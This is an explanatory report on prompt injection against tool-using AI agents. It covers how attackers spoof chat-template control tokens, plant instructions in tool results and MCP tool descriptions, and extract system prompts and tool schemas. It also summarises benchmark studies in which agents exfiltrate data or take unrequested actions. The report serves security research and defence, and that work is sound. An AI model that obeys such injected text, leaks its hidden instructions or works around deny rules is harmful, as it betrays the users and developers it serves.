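# How attackers exploit knowledge of an agent's tool-calling format and interface conventions

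## What is an agent's tool-calling interface, and where does an injection enter it?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can take actions such as searching the web, reading a mailbox, moving money or running code. The model itself only produces text. To act, it writes a request in an agreed form, and a surrounding program, the harness, recognises the request, carries it out and returns the result as more text. The tool-calling interface that governs this exchange consists of the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), machine-readable descriptions of the tools (the tool schemas), a format that marks who wrote each message, and a syntax for calls.

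Much of what an agent reads is written by strangers, who can include instructions in it. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), by the software developer Simon Willison, traces the problem to the mixing of trusted and untrusted text in one input. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" for it in 2022, after SQL injection, an older attack on databases that exploits the same flaw. An attacker who knows the exact form of an agent's tool-calling interface can write text that looks like part of it. Some developers publish their interfaces, and other interfaces leak.

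### One request through the loop

Hugging Face, which makes a library for running open models, follows a weather request from start to finish in its guide *Tool use*. The developer writes a function that takes a location and a unit and returns a temperature. The library builds the tool schema from the function's name, its arguments and a comment describing its purpose. The schema omits the function's code, so the model chooses tools by their descriptions alone. The system prompt instructs the model to answer weather queries in the unit used at the requested location. The user then asks for the temperature in Paris.

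The model's first output is a short block of structured text that names the temperature function and gives two arguments, "Paris, France" and "celsius". The model filled in France and Celsius, which the user had not mentioned. The block has no effect outside the conversation until the harness parses it and runs the function. The harness then appends the result, the string "22", as a message with the role "tool". The model runs again on the longer conversation and writes that it is 22°C in Paris.

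OpenAI's developer documentation, *Function calling*, breaks the same exchange into five steps: a request that lists the tools, a call from the model, execution by the application, a second request carrying the output, and a final answer or further calls. Each call has an identifier, which the result must repeat so that the two can be matched. Developers can also switch on a strict mode that forces every call to fit its schema. There is no comparable check on the result, although that is where other people's text enters the exchange. The result is usually a string in whatever format the developer likes, and the model interprets it as best it can.

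### One stream of tokens

A developer works with a conversation as a list of messages, each with an author, but the model receives it as a single sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat model continues a sequence of tokens, the numbered units into which a tokenizer cuts text. A chat template converts the list of messages into that sequence and inserts markers to show where each message starts and who wrote it. Two models fine-tuned from the same base, Mistral-7B, use different markers, and either would do drastically worse with the wrong ones. The template commonly ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

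OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a complete example for two models whose weights anyone can download. Their template, harmony, renders a weather request as one continuous text. The text begins with a system message containing the model's identity, the date and the level of reasoning effort. A developer message then asks for a friendly tone and declares one weather tool, with a comment explaining each argument. The user's question about San Francisco and the opening of the assistant's turn follow. The model then writes a line of reasoning in a channel for private analysis and a message addressed to the weather function, with the location in JSON (a standard data notation). It ends with a marker that signals a call.

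The printed example mistakenly uses two names for the same tool. The developer message declares `get_current_weather`, but the model calls `get_weather`. A call is only text until a program connects it to a function, and a harness that matches names exactly would find no function for this one.

Harmony also ranks roles by priority for when instructions conflict: system, developer, user, assistant, then tool. The order follows trust, since the company or developer writes the top layers, while a tool result may contain anything that anyone has put on a web page. OpenAI trained the models to follow this ranking, but nothing in the stream enforces it. Willison writes that everything is joined into one sequence, and that models cannot reliably weigh an instruction by its origin.

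### Control tokens and their look-alikes

The tokenizer for the gpt-oss models has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. Nearly all of them represent pieces of ordinary text, but a few are control tokens, which only mark structure, such as the start of a message. Each control token has a written form so that people can refer to it in documentation, and anyone can type that form into an email.

The tokenizer may convert the typed characters into the reserved number, in which case the model receives exactly what it would have received from the harness, and no test on that token, by the model or anything else, could reveal who wrote it. Or the tokenizer may split the characters into ordinary tokens, as it would any other string. Both cases look the same to a person reading the screen, but the model receives different inputs. In the second case, it can distinguish the typed characters from the real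 token if it has been trained to use that difference.

Some libraries encode any special token found in a string as regular text, as one tokenizer in the PyTorch documentation does, but this seems to be the exception. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) started from 400 of the most popular open text models and surveyed the 256 that had a chat template, a control token and a tokenizer that would load safely. Every tokenizer that the survey could analyse turned a control string inside a user's message into the reserved token, and 99.6 percent also did so through the template-rendering call that serving software uses.

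Hugging Face tokenizers have an option that splits such strings into ordinary text. It acts only on tokens that the model's publisher has registered as "special", and 56.2 percent of the surveyed models register at least one control token as something else. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) examined another set of 400 popular chat models and found 15 in which 5 to 13 tokens of the tool protocol, such as those marking tool calls, tool responses and reasoning, stayed whole with the option on. Four models also left a role marker exposed. A developer using one of the 15 models could therefore turn the option on and still leave exposed the part of the format that agents depend on most.

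Both surveys cover models with public tokenizers. Providers of closed models typically do not disclose their templates, and outsiders cannot run the same count on those models.

### Where the injection enters

In a direct prompt injection, the user types the overriding instruction, whereas in an indirect one, an attacker hides it in content that the agent will read while working for someone else. The attacker has little room to do this in the Paris example, where the tool returns only a number, but a great deal when a tool returns free text. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who asks a health application for reviews of a dentist. Each review has a name, a rating and a body, and the attacker can write free text only in the body. One review's body contains an instruction to book an appointment. The attack succeeds if the agent books the appointment instead of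 just reporting the reviews.

The general case has the same parts. A user gives an instruction that requires a tool, and the agent calls it. The tool's response contains the attacker's instruction, which usually requires a second tool that the user never asked for. The injected text therefore enters at the lowest rank in the hierarchy, and the attacker needs the model to treat it as higher-ranked. In June 2025, Willison listed reports from the previous few weeks of such attacks outside the laboratory, against Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub's official tool server and GitLab's Duo chatbot.

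Knowledge of an agent's interface and placement are separate advantages for an attacker, though people often confuse them. Interface knowledge covers the prompt, the schemas, the template or the call syntax. Placement means being able to put text where the agent will read it, by sending an email, posting a review or filing a bug report. An attack requires placement but can work without interface knowledge. A leak supplies only knowledge, so someone with a leaked system prompt still needs a route into the agent's input. Someone who knows only the victim's email address may already have one.

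An attacker who controls a tool's description is in a stronger position than either. OpenAI inserts function definitions into the system message, and harmony puts them in the developer message, so the text of a description is meant to outrank the user's messages. This is harmless when a developer writes all the tools. It is riskier under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which agents discover and call external tools, because MCP encourages users to combine tools from different sources. An attacker who supplies one of those tools can put instructions directly in its description, without relying on the model to obey text in a lower-ranked tool result.

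### How much the attacker knows

Studies of injection assume very different amounts of attacker knowledge, and a success rate means little without that detail. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (Deng, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) assumes close to the minimum. The attacker can place content and query the agent, but has no access to the weights, the system prompt, the record of the agent's steps or the chat template. These limits are less restrictive than they sound, because the attacker can observe the outputs and revise the text repeatedly.

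*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) likewise assumes that the attacker cannot see the user's instruction or the agent's internal prompts. The attacker knows the native template, the one the target model was trained on, for six open models but not for three closed ones. The attacker's knowledge of the tools varies with the benchmark. In one variant of the attack, the injected text names the actual tools on InjecAgent but refers to them only vaguely on AgentDojo.

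The standard attack in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses another kind of knowledge, the names of the user and the model. The benchmark also records the sequence of tool calls that would achieve each malicious goal, so researchers can build attacks that also use knowledge of the tools.

The best-informed attacker can read the full system prompt, the schemas, the template and transcripts of earlier runs. For an open model, much of this is public from the start because the template ships with the weights. An adaptive attacker knows what defence is in place and adjusts to it, whether or not they have read the system prompt.

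### What the benchmarks count

InjecAgent has 1,054 test cases, which pair each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions. Zhan and colleagues started from 330 tools that earlier researchers had specified, and found 17 that return content an outsider could alter. They had GPT-4 draft the cases and corrected them by hand. About 30 percent of the drafted attacker instructions lacked some detail that the tool needed, such as the currency for a sale of Bitcoin, and the researchers filled it in. That was sensible, because an attack that fails over a missing argument doesn't show whether the agent would have resisted it. It also means every case has some knowledge of the tools' arguments built into it.

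The test assumes that the agent has already called the right tool, presents the poisoned response and checks what the agent does next. For the 30 direct-harm instructions, the attack succeeds if the next action is the harmful call. For the 32 data-stealing instructions, the agent must first fetch the private data and then send it to the attacker. GPT-4 simulates the tool's reply to the fetch. An agent built on GPT-4 with a general-purpose prompt fetched the data in 32.7 percent of valid cases. Once it had the data, it sent it to the attacker 97.7 percent of the time.

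InjecAgent's headline figure, ASR-valid, is the attack success rate among outputs that the harness can parse. ASR-all is the rate among all outputs, including the unparseable ones that weak models often produce. If 40 of 100 outputs are garbled and 15 of the other 60 carry out the attack, ASR-valid is 25 percent and ASR-all is 15 percent.

AgentDojo has the agent carry out whole tasks in four simulated environments (an office workspace, Slack, travel booking and banking) with 74 tools. The agent must decide which tools to call, sometimes making 18 calls in a row. The benchmark has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 security cases. Debenedetti and colleagues determine success with ordinary code that checks the environment's final state, such as whether the money moved or the email went out. They rejected a language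 model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

They report three numbers. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes with no attack present. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without any malicious side effect. The targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is fully met, so partial success counts as failure. For example, one travel goal was to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal data. It scored 0 percent against GPT-4o, although the model often did one of the two.

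A low attack success rate can therefore mean either that the agent resisted or that it wasn't capable enough to complete the attacker's task. The second reason probably explains why the more capable models of 2024 tended to be easier to attack on AgentDojo. Average rates also hide large differences between cases. The same attack succeeded 0 percent of the time on the Paris goal but in 92 percent of the Slack cases, where the attacker controls much of what the tools return.

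Attack success rates also depend on the injection's wording. When Zhan and colleagues put a fixed, emphatic order to ignore earlier instructions in front of each injection, the rate rose from 23.6 to 47.0 percent against prompted GPT-4 but fell from 11.4 to 3.4 percent against Claude 2. Two figures from the same benchmark aren't always comparable either. For example, Chang and colleagues leave out AgentDojo's workspace environment, which supplies 240 of the original 629 cases. Even on the full set, a rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about four points either way if the cases are treated as independent, so a gap of a point or two between attacks is weak evidence that one is better.

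## How do outsiders learn an agent's prompts, tool schemas and call format?

Outsiders can read much of an agent's interface without attacking anything. Developers publish large parts of it, a few have released more by mistake, and volunteers collect prompts extracted from commercial products. An attacker who finds nothing in these places can ask the agent itself for the information, which often works at least partly. The chat template of a closed model is probably the hardest part to obtain, because the provider applies it on its own servers and customers never handle it.

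### What developers publish

The chat templates of open models are public, and so is OpenAI's format for gpt-oss. The MCP specification has to be public because MCP connects agents to tools built by developers who may not know those agents exist. It defines how a server describes its tools and how an agent calls them. An attacker can run a client and request the tool schemas of any server it can connect to. *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey that found 67,057 MCP servers listed in six public registries.

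Anyone can read the system prompts of open-source agents, such as Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, two coding agents that run in a terminal. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) checked the results of their own extraction attempts against the source code of both. Some developers publish only the prompt, as xAI did for its chatbot Grok.

A system prompt can be very short. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) prints all 33 lines of the system prompt for Ark, a small research agent. According to the paper, a prompt of this kind should cover the response format, the available tools, limits on permissions and file access, and the conditions for ending a task. A prompt that covers these gives an attacker most of what they would want to know about the interface.

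Often only some of these details are public, however. A company that builds a support agent on an open model has a public template but a private prompt. An open-source agent connected to a closed model has public prompts and tools but an undisclosed template.

### The Claude Code release

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the user's computer, where it can edit files and execute commands, and calls a Claude model on Anthropic's servers. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally made the agent's source code public through version 2.1.88 on npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript software. Publishers of closed software normally upload a compressed version that is hard to read, but this release also included a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed code to the original. The source map pointed to an archive of the full source on Anthropic's cloud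 storage, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). The security researcher Chaofan Shou found it and posted about it on X.

The archive held about 513,000 lines of code in 1,906 files, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code source leak exploited to spread malware* (2026). The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic withdrew the version and called the incident "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach." Anthropic said no sensitive customer data or credentials were involved.

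The leak exposed Claude Code's harness. It did not include the weights of any Claude model, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*. Engineers who studied the code found more than 40 tools, each with its own module and permission checks, according to *Inside Claude Code*. Expert Insights' *Anthropic Accidentally Leaks Claude Code Source In npm Release Mistake* (2026) lists system prompts among the exposed material. A client like this doesn't need to contain Claude's chat template, because Anthropic applies the template on its own servers.

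The leak probably added less to attackers' knowledge of the prompts than its size suggests. According to Axios, outside developers had already reverse-engineered Claude Code, and the main novelty was the roadmap of unreleased features. An early version had exposed its source in February 2025. Anyone who installs the tool has the package on their own disk. Zheng and colleagues compared the prompts they had extracted with text that others had recovered by decompiling the package. Readable source code does make the permission logic much easier to study. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, warned Nolan that such details could help sophisticated attackers work around safeguards.

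The best-documented consequence is that developers copied the code. *Inside Claude Code* reports more than 40,000 forks, which are developers' own copies of the repository. Anthropic sent GitHub a copyright notice that took down about 8,100 repositories, including legitimate copies of its own public Claude Code repository. It then withdrew the notice for all but one repository and 96 forks, according to Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Counters Massive Code Leak With 8,000 Copyright Takedowns*.

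Criminals also used the leak as bait, and within 24 hours they were distributing malware to curious developers through fake "leaked Claude Code" repositories. TrendAI's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* identifies this as an existing campaign that switched to a new theme. The attackers needed only the news of the leak and didn't have to understand Claude Code's interface.

IT Brief New Zealand reports that researchers found a security flaw in Claude Code while examining the leaked source. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* (2026) credits the company Adversa AI with finding it. When a command contained a very long chain of subcommands, Claude Code stopped enforcing its deny rules directly and asked the user for approval instead. That is weak protection in automated workflows that grant approval automatically. The leak did not create the flaw, and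 researchers might have found it in the decompiled package anyway. Its discovery is evidence that the source was useful to people looking for weaknesses, but not that attackers exploited the flaw.

### Collections of extracted prompts

*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) names three public GitHub collections of leaked system prompts, which an attacker can read without using the products. Li and colleagues took some of their most realistic test prompts from these collections. Those prompts contain tools, multi-step logic and safety rules, and the longest are around 4,000 tokens. Xie and colleagues used one of the same collections for their study of six coding agents.

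Nobody outside the vendors can be sure that an extracted prompt is correct. It may be incomplete or out of date, or the model may have paraphrased parts of it during extraction. Xie and colleagues defend their choice by citing the curator's record, which includes recognised contributions to OpenAI's bug-bounty programme, but they concede that the prompts may be incomplete or belong to another version. Even a flawed copy may be good enough for an attacker if its tool names are right.

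### Questioning the product

An outsider can also try to get the prompt from the model itself. Zheng and colleagues automated this with a coding agent that chose among 28 hand-designed techniques and learned which ones worked on each target. They reported extracting prompts from all 41 commercial models they tried, and from 85 percent of them on the first attempt.

That figure depends on a generous definition of success. The researchers could not see most of the real prompts, so they measured whether repeated attempts and different techniques produced similar answers. They used an embedding model to convert each answer into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and scored each pair of answers by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 for identical texts. An average of 0.7 or more counted as a successful extraction, so a model that gave the same vague description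 of itself every time would pass.

Only 2 percent of the recovered prompts were verbatim, and 29 percent were detailed descriptions with specific rules. The remaining 68 percent contained little more than a basic identity and generic guidelines to be helpful and harmless. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer. Such answers could come from training as easily as from a hidden prompt, so the 100 percent figure is weak evidence of how often an attacker would recover a working interface.

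Comparisons with known prompts are more informative. A Grok model's answers had a similarity of 0.89 to the prompt xAI had published. The similarity was 0.87 for Gemini CLI and 0.67 for Codex CLI. Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.5, disclosed its 6,973-token instructions after a plain request.

Telling a model to keep its prompt secret made little difference. Zheng and colleagues planted known prompts in four models from different companies and measured how similar the extracted text was to the originals. The average similarity was 0.72 without protection, 0.68 with a simple instruction not to reveal the prompt, and 0.59 with a long instruction that described the extraction techniques. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked slightly more with the simple instruction than without it.

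Li and colleagues found that a standard method for extracting agent prompts did progressively worse as the prompts grew longer. They tested it on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with 150 prompts they wrote or collected at five levels of complexity, from a persona of about 100 tokens to production prompts. The method also did worse when the model's reasoning and tool calls were hidden and the attacker saw only the final answer, as in many products.

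Their own method reconstructs a prompt section by section. On average, it recovered 31 percent of the prompts' structural keywords, such as names of operations and constraints, against 20 percent for the best older method. In one of its better results, it recovered all three of a warehouse assistant's tools and the rule to consider reordering when stock fell below ten units. It also added duties that were not in the original prompt, such as regulatory compliance. The tool names were correct, but an attacker would have no obvious way to tell the real parts of the reconstruction from the invented ones.

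Similarity scores can hide such errors. Li and colleagues took a sentence that told an agent to read a user's calendar and summarise upcoming events, then changed it to tell the agent to refuse. The two sentences scored 97 out of 100 on BERTScore, a common similarity measure. A structured paraphrase that kept the original meaning scored only 87.

### Hidden text in tool arguments

Xie and colleagues looked for the prompt in the arguments of the model's tool calls, whereas the methods above mostly look in its ordinary replies. They connected their own tool to each of six coding agents (Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot, Windsurf, Cline and Trae) and found that models often copied hidden instructions into the tool's arguments, even when the models refused to reveal those instructions in chat.

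The researchers argue that developers train models to recognise requests for disclosure, whereas filling in a tool's argument looks routine. A tool call has to match a schema, so the model searches its context for a suitable value. The leak can happen only if the hidden text is in that context, the tool's operator can read the arguments, and the harness sends them without effective filtering.

In the first experiment, Xie and colleagues simulated agents by giving five models the prompts from the public collection. They ran each method ten times for every combination of agent and model, and compared the output with the original prompt. Average similarity for the new method ranged from 0.89 on Claude Code to 0.96 on Cline. None of the nine older methods exceeded 0.70 on any agent.

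The gap is real, but a similarity of 0.6 does not mean that an attacker got 60 percent of the prompt. The older methods often scored around that level by returning a refusal or a few paraphrased fragments. The researchers also measured edit distance, which compares wording and is lower for closer matches. On Claude Code, the new method scored 0.65 and the best older one 0.66. The recovered text was therefore close in meaning, but not necessarily a faithful copy.

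The simulated agents contained the reference prompts, so the scores are a fair test of whether a model reveals a prompt of that kind. However, the scores cannot establish that the collected prompts match the ones vendors use. The simulation also omits any filters a vendor has placed around its model.

The second experiment tested the actual products, whose true prompts were not available for comparison. For each method, the researchers kept the attempt out of ten that leaked the most text. They then calculated "pseudo-recall" by dividing the number of sentences in that attempt by the number of different sentences found by all the methods together. If a prompt has 200 sentences and one method finds 20 while the others find none, that method scores a perfect 1.00 with only a tenth of the prompt. The researchers could therefore use pseudo-recall to rank methods, but not to tell how much of the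 prompt remained hidden. They also checked the leaked passages by hand and found recognisable role descriptions, tool schemas and safety policies.

The new method performed best in 18 of 25 pairs of agent and model. In five of the other seven, no method leaked anything. Four of those five were GPT-5 in Copilot, Cursor, Trae and Windsurf. In Cline, GPT-5 did leak text through tool arguments. Xie and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained GPT-5 not to output such content and that something also cleans its tool arguments. The Cline result suggests that training is only part of the explanation. Users connect Cline to a model with their own credentials, whereas the other agents use a service managed by the vendor, who may have added filters. Cline is also open source, so an attacker could read its prompt directly.

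Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked through tool arguments in Cline and Windsurf but leaked nothing in Trae. In Cursor and Copilot, older chat-based methods recovered much more from it than the new tool-argument method did, scoring 0.78 against 0 in Cursor and 0.87 against 0.13 in Copilot. These two results reverse the main finding, so tool arguments are not always the weaker point. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 leaked through arguments in every agent where the researchers tried them.

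The comparison may also make chat look safer than it is. Xie and colleagues got nothing from Claude Code with the older methods, but Zheng and colleagues got its prompt by asking plainly, though with a different Claude model. Perhaps models had learned to recognise the well-known tricks and were less likely to refuse an ordinary request. Xie and colleagues tested extraction only on models from 2025. They tested newer ones only in the second half of their study, where they used recovered prompts to hijack agents' tool calls.

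### Leaks beyond the system prompt

An agent can protect its system prompt and still reveal the rest of its interface. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes a test by the French security company Quarkslab on a client's customer-support assistant in a pre-production environment. The assistant refused every direct question about itself, and the testers never obtained its system prompt in more than 200 attempts.

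The testers' first 130 attempts failed. They then asked ordinary support questions that specified the format of the answer, and the assistant began to include its internal data. This revealed its specialised agents, the tools it called and their arguments, its safety classifier's results, and the company's internal instructions for support staff. The testers had already identified the underlying framework, LangChain, from a prefix on the identifiers attached to the assistant's answers.

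Quarkslab could not publish details of the client's system, so El Yadini demonstrated the weakness on a simplified copy with a different model. The copy shows how the leak works, but not how often it would succeed elsewhere. For both systems, the only safeguard against disclosure El Yadini describes is an instruction in the system prompt to refuse certain questions. The demonstration server passed on whatever the model wrote. El Yadini concludes that only filtering the output fixes the problem. Xie and colleagues reached a similar view after two standard detectors classified their tool's description as harmless.

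What an outsider can see of an agent's output therefore matters as much as where the agent stores its secrets. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue this for private data in general in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*. In their tests of tool-using agents, leakage depended strongly on which outputs were visible and on the model's provider.

Custom GPTs are an easier target. Users build these versions of ChatGPT by writing instructions, uploading files and connecting tools, and can offer them to others through OpenAI's store. In *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*, Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025) extracted the instructions of the most popular ones more than 80 percent of the time, and obtained custom tools and knowledge files on every attempt. They also cite a survey of the top 10,000 GPT apps in which nearly 90 percent of system prompts were exposed. Because these apps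 share a platform, a technique that works on one has a good chance of working on many others.

Wu and colleagues then rebuilt some of the GPTs with defensive wording in their instructions, which they found effective against the same attacks. Zheng and colleagues had much less success with a simple instruction, but the two studies used different wording and different attacks. A defence that stops a fixed set of attacks may not stop an attacker who keeps trying new ones.

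### Why one extraction is enough

A vendor usually gives every user of a coding agent the same system prompt and built-in tools. Xie and colleagues rely on this in their attack. The attacker installs the same version of the agent as the victim, extracts the system prompt, and uses it to prepare an attack on the victim's copy. The victim sees no sign of the extraction because it happens on the attacker's own computer.

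An attacker extracting an agent's prompt is also its user, which removes most of the practical obstacles. Leaking a prompt through tool arguments requires the user to connect an untrusted tool. A cautious user might not, but an attacker can connect any tool, approve every warning and start again after each refusal. If one attempt in ten succeeds and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. Because the attacker can retry, the best of ten attempts is a reasonable measure of extraction, though it would exaggerate the danger of an attack that gets only one chance against each victim.

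The first person who extracts this text can also post it in a public collection, so others don't have to repeat the work. The text then remains useful until the vendor changes the relevant parts. For example, Xie and colleagues found that newer versions of Cursor and Claude Code no longer put full tool descriptions in the system prompt, so an older extraction would misrepresent what the model sees.

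An attacker who extracts these details from their own copy of the agent also learns only what it shares with the victim's copy. They do not learn the victim's files, conversation or additional tools, so an attack that depends on any of these still requires information about that victim.

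## Do injections succeed more often when the attacker knows the tools and the system prompt?

The cleanest test would run the same attack twice against one agent, once with injected text that draws on the agent's tool names, arguments or system prompt, and once with text that makes the same demand in general terms. If the tasks, the position of the injected text and the number of attempts stayed the same, any difference in the attack success rate would come from what the attacker knew. Researchers have tested knowledge of the user's and model's names this way. The nearest comparison for tool names has flaws, and the evidence on system prompts consists mostly of arguments and demonstrations.

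### The names of the user and the model

AgentDojo's standard attack is a message that claims to come from the user and tells the agent to do another task first. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues tried it on GPT-4o with six forms of address, naming the user and the model correctly, wrongly or not at all. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on the same model, but their attacks told a banking agent to email out personal data it had seen while working. The table gives the attack success rate for each form.

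| What the injected text named | Debenedetti and colleagues, all environments | Alizadeh and colleagues, banking |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45.8% | 12.69% |
| Wrong user | 23.2% | 11.1% |
| Wrong model | 23.7% | 11.1% |
| Correct user | 46.1% | 15.8% |
| Correct model | 44.8% | 14.25% |
| Both correct | 47.7% | 16.79% |

Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that attacks benefit only marginally from such side information. Getting both names right raised the success rate by 1.9 points, or about 12 of AgentDojo's 629 cases, which is within the margin of error. Attacks with only the correct model name succeeded slightly less often, which looks like noise.

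The 4.1% gain that Alizadeh and colleagues report is a rise of 4.1 percentage points, from 12.69% to 16.79%. The relative increase is almost a third, but this makes the effect sound larger than it is, because the starting rate was low and the test was small. Their main experiments on these tasks pair 16 user requests with four injections, and 4.1% of those 64 pairs is two or three cases.

The two studies' results differ most on the effect of wrong names. A single wrong name halved the success rate on AgentDojo but lowered it by only 1.6 points in the banking test. Both tests used the same model and style of message, and neither study explains the difference.

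An attacker who doesn't know the user's or model's name can leave it out. On AgentDojo's figures, correct names raise the attack's success rate by 1.9 points and a wrong one lowers it by about 22, so guessing helps only if the guess is right more than 22 / (22 + 1.9), or 92 percent, of the time. On the banking figures, correct names add 4.1 points and a wrong one subtracts 1.59, so the threshold is 1.59 / (1.59 + 4.1), or 28 percent. In both cases, hiding the names lowers a careful attacker's success rate by only a few points. The names are also hard to hide, since someone who emails the victim usually knows the victim's name and many vendors disclose which model their product runs.

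### Naming the tools

AgentDojo also includes a "tool knowledge" attack. It uses the standard "important instructions" message and adds the name of the tool to call and the arguments to give it.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports results for both attacks on GPT-4o. The study tested "firewalls", language models that filter what an agent sends to its tools and what comes back. With no defence, the generic attack succeeded in 57.69 percent of cases and the tool-knowledge attack in 34.22 percent. At face value, naming the tools lowered the success rate by 23 percentage points.

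That gap is probably not a clean measurement of the effect of tool knowledge. The two rates have the same uncertainty, ±3.07, which would be a strange coincidence for separate experiments. Bhagwatkar and colleagues reused published results for some earlier defences that they could not reproduce, and the 57.69 percent may also have come from earlier work. It closely matches the rate Debenedetti and colleagues found for a stronger attack that used the best of four wordings for each case and added 10 points to the standard attack's 47.7 percent. If the number comes from there, Bhagwatkar and colleagues are comparing an attack that uses tool knowledge with a best-of-four attack.

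The set of cases may also differ, because AgentDojo had grown from 629 cases to 949 by the time of the firewall study. The 34.22 percent is an unweighted average of four environments, which range from 11.61 percent in the workspace to 60.63 percent in Slack. Weighting every case equally would give about 23 percent, because most of the cases are in the workspace.

One of the firewalls, which removes unnecessary data from the arguments of tool calls, allows a better comparison. Bhagwatkar and colleagues built it, so they could not have copied its results from an earlier paper, and the uncertainties differ as they should. The generic attack again succeeded more often, 18.15 percent of the time compared with 13.39 percent for the tool-knowledge attack. However, this firewall edits the arguments that the tool-knowledge attack spells out, so the result may not hold for an undefended agent.

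In one row of the results, however, the tool-knowledge attack did better than the generic attack. With a standard injection detector in place, it succeeded 14.00 percent of the time, compared with 7.95 percent for the generic attack, though the generic figure may again come from earlier work. There is no good evidence that naming the tools helped against GPT-4o, and some evidence that it made the attack less successful. For the other three models, the paper gives AgentDojo rates only for the tool-knowledge attack: 36.32 percent for Llama 3.3 70B, 38.37 percent for Qwen3 32B and 20.96 percent for Qwen3 8B.

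Correct information may make an attack less effective because it also makes the message longer and more conspicuous. Bhagwatkar and colleagues similarly suspect that recent models have learned to ignore blatant attacks, which would explain why InjecAgent's emphatic order to ignore earlier instructions lowered the success rate against GPT-4o from 8.3 to 3.8 percent. But the same order raised the rate against Llama 3.3 70B from 69.3 to 93.0 percent. Since the same wording can have opposite effects on two models, the tool-knowledge result for GPT-4o is a poor guide to other models.

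### What a tool's name does to the agent

A tool's name might also affect an attack by influencing the agent, whether or not the attacker knows the name. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam et al., 2026) tested this by renaming tools in three benchmarks while keeping the harmful action and the scoring the same.

In the study's AgentDojo test, giving a tool that the attack needed a more threatening name and description hardly changed the attack success rate against GPT-4o-mini, which went from 22.74 to 22.24 percent (a difference of −0.50 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of −3.65 to +2.51). The change had a larger effect on benign utility. When the users' own tasks required the renamed tool, the agent completed fewer of them (a difference of −5.36 points, with an interval of −10.00 to −0.71).

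Even that drop is uncertain. Tasks that did not use the renamed tool improved by 5.24 points, which the renaming cannot explain. Karamchandani and colleagues mention drift in the provider's model as a possible cause and treat the effect on utility as suggestive.

Names made a bigger difference in the other two benchmarks. Agent Security Bench offers the agent a malicious tool, often with a name that reveals it is malicious. Replacing those names with neutral ones raised the attack success rate from 36.67 to 48.34 percent on GPT-5-mini and from 20.85 to 34.06 percent on Claude Haiku 4.5. MCPTox hides a malicious instruction in the description of a harmlessly named tool. Giving that tool a threatening name lowered the rate on GPT-5-mini from 32.02 to 21.02 percent.

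The threatening words may not have caused most of that fall. Karamchandani and colleagues also tested harmless names that matched the threatening ones in length, capitalisation and number of tokens, and these lowered the rate on GPT-5-mini by 8.54 points, compared with 11.00 for the threatening names.

All of this is only indirect evidence about attackers' knowledge, because the researchers changed what the agent saw, not what the attacker knew. When they renamed a malicious tool in Agent Security Bench, they also put the new name in the injected text, so the attacker always had the right name. An attacker who supplies a tool can also choose a good name for it, which is a different advantage from learning the name of someone else's tool.

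The AgentDojo result is more relevant to the question. The injected text stayed the same while the name of the tool it needed changed, and the agent carried out the attack about as often. This suggests that attackers who have an outdated tool name, or none, may not succeed much less often. But the result comes from one small model, and the interval includes a drop of more than three points.

Knowledge seems to help an attacker more when the attacker supplies a tool. *ToolTweak* (2025) describes an attack that refines a tool's name and description until agents prefer it to competing tools. Agents chose the target tool about 20 percent of the time without the attack, around 60 percent when the attacker knew neither the users' queries nor the competing tools, and around 80 percent when the attacker knew both. Knowledge therefore contributed about a third of the total gain. It makes sense that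 it would help here, since the attacker's tool has to compete with particular other tools, while an instruction hidden in an email does not.

### Tools within reach

A list of the agent's tools could help an attacker avoid requesting actions the agent can't perform, such as transferring money when it can only read email.

The tools available to an agent affect whether an injection succeeds. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a defence in which GPT-4o chose the tools it needed for the user's task before it read any untrusted content. The attack success rate fell to 7.5 percent. In many cases, the user's task only required tools that read data, while the attack required tools that send or change it. The defence cannot help when both require the same tools, which was true of 17 percent of the cases.

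Bhagwatkar and colleagues found a similar effect in Agent Security Bench, which adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even if the agent did not choose them. When the researchers let GPT-4o choose freely from the full set, which still included those tools, the attack success rate fell from around 70 percent to 9.25 percent. Much of the original rate therefore came from the benchmark's setup.

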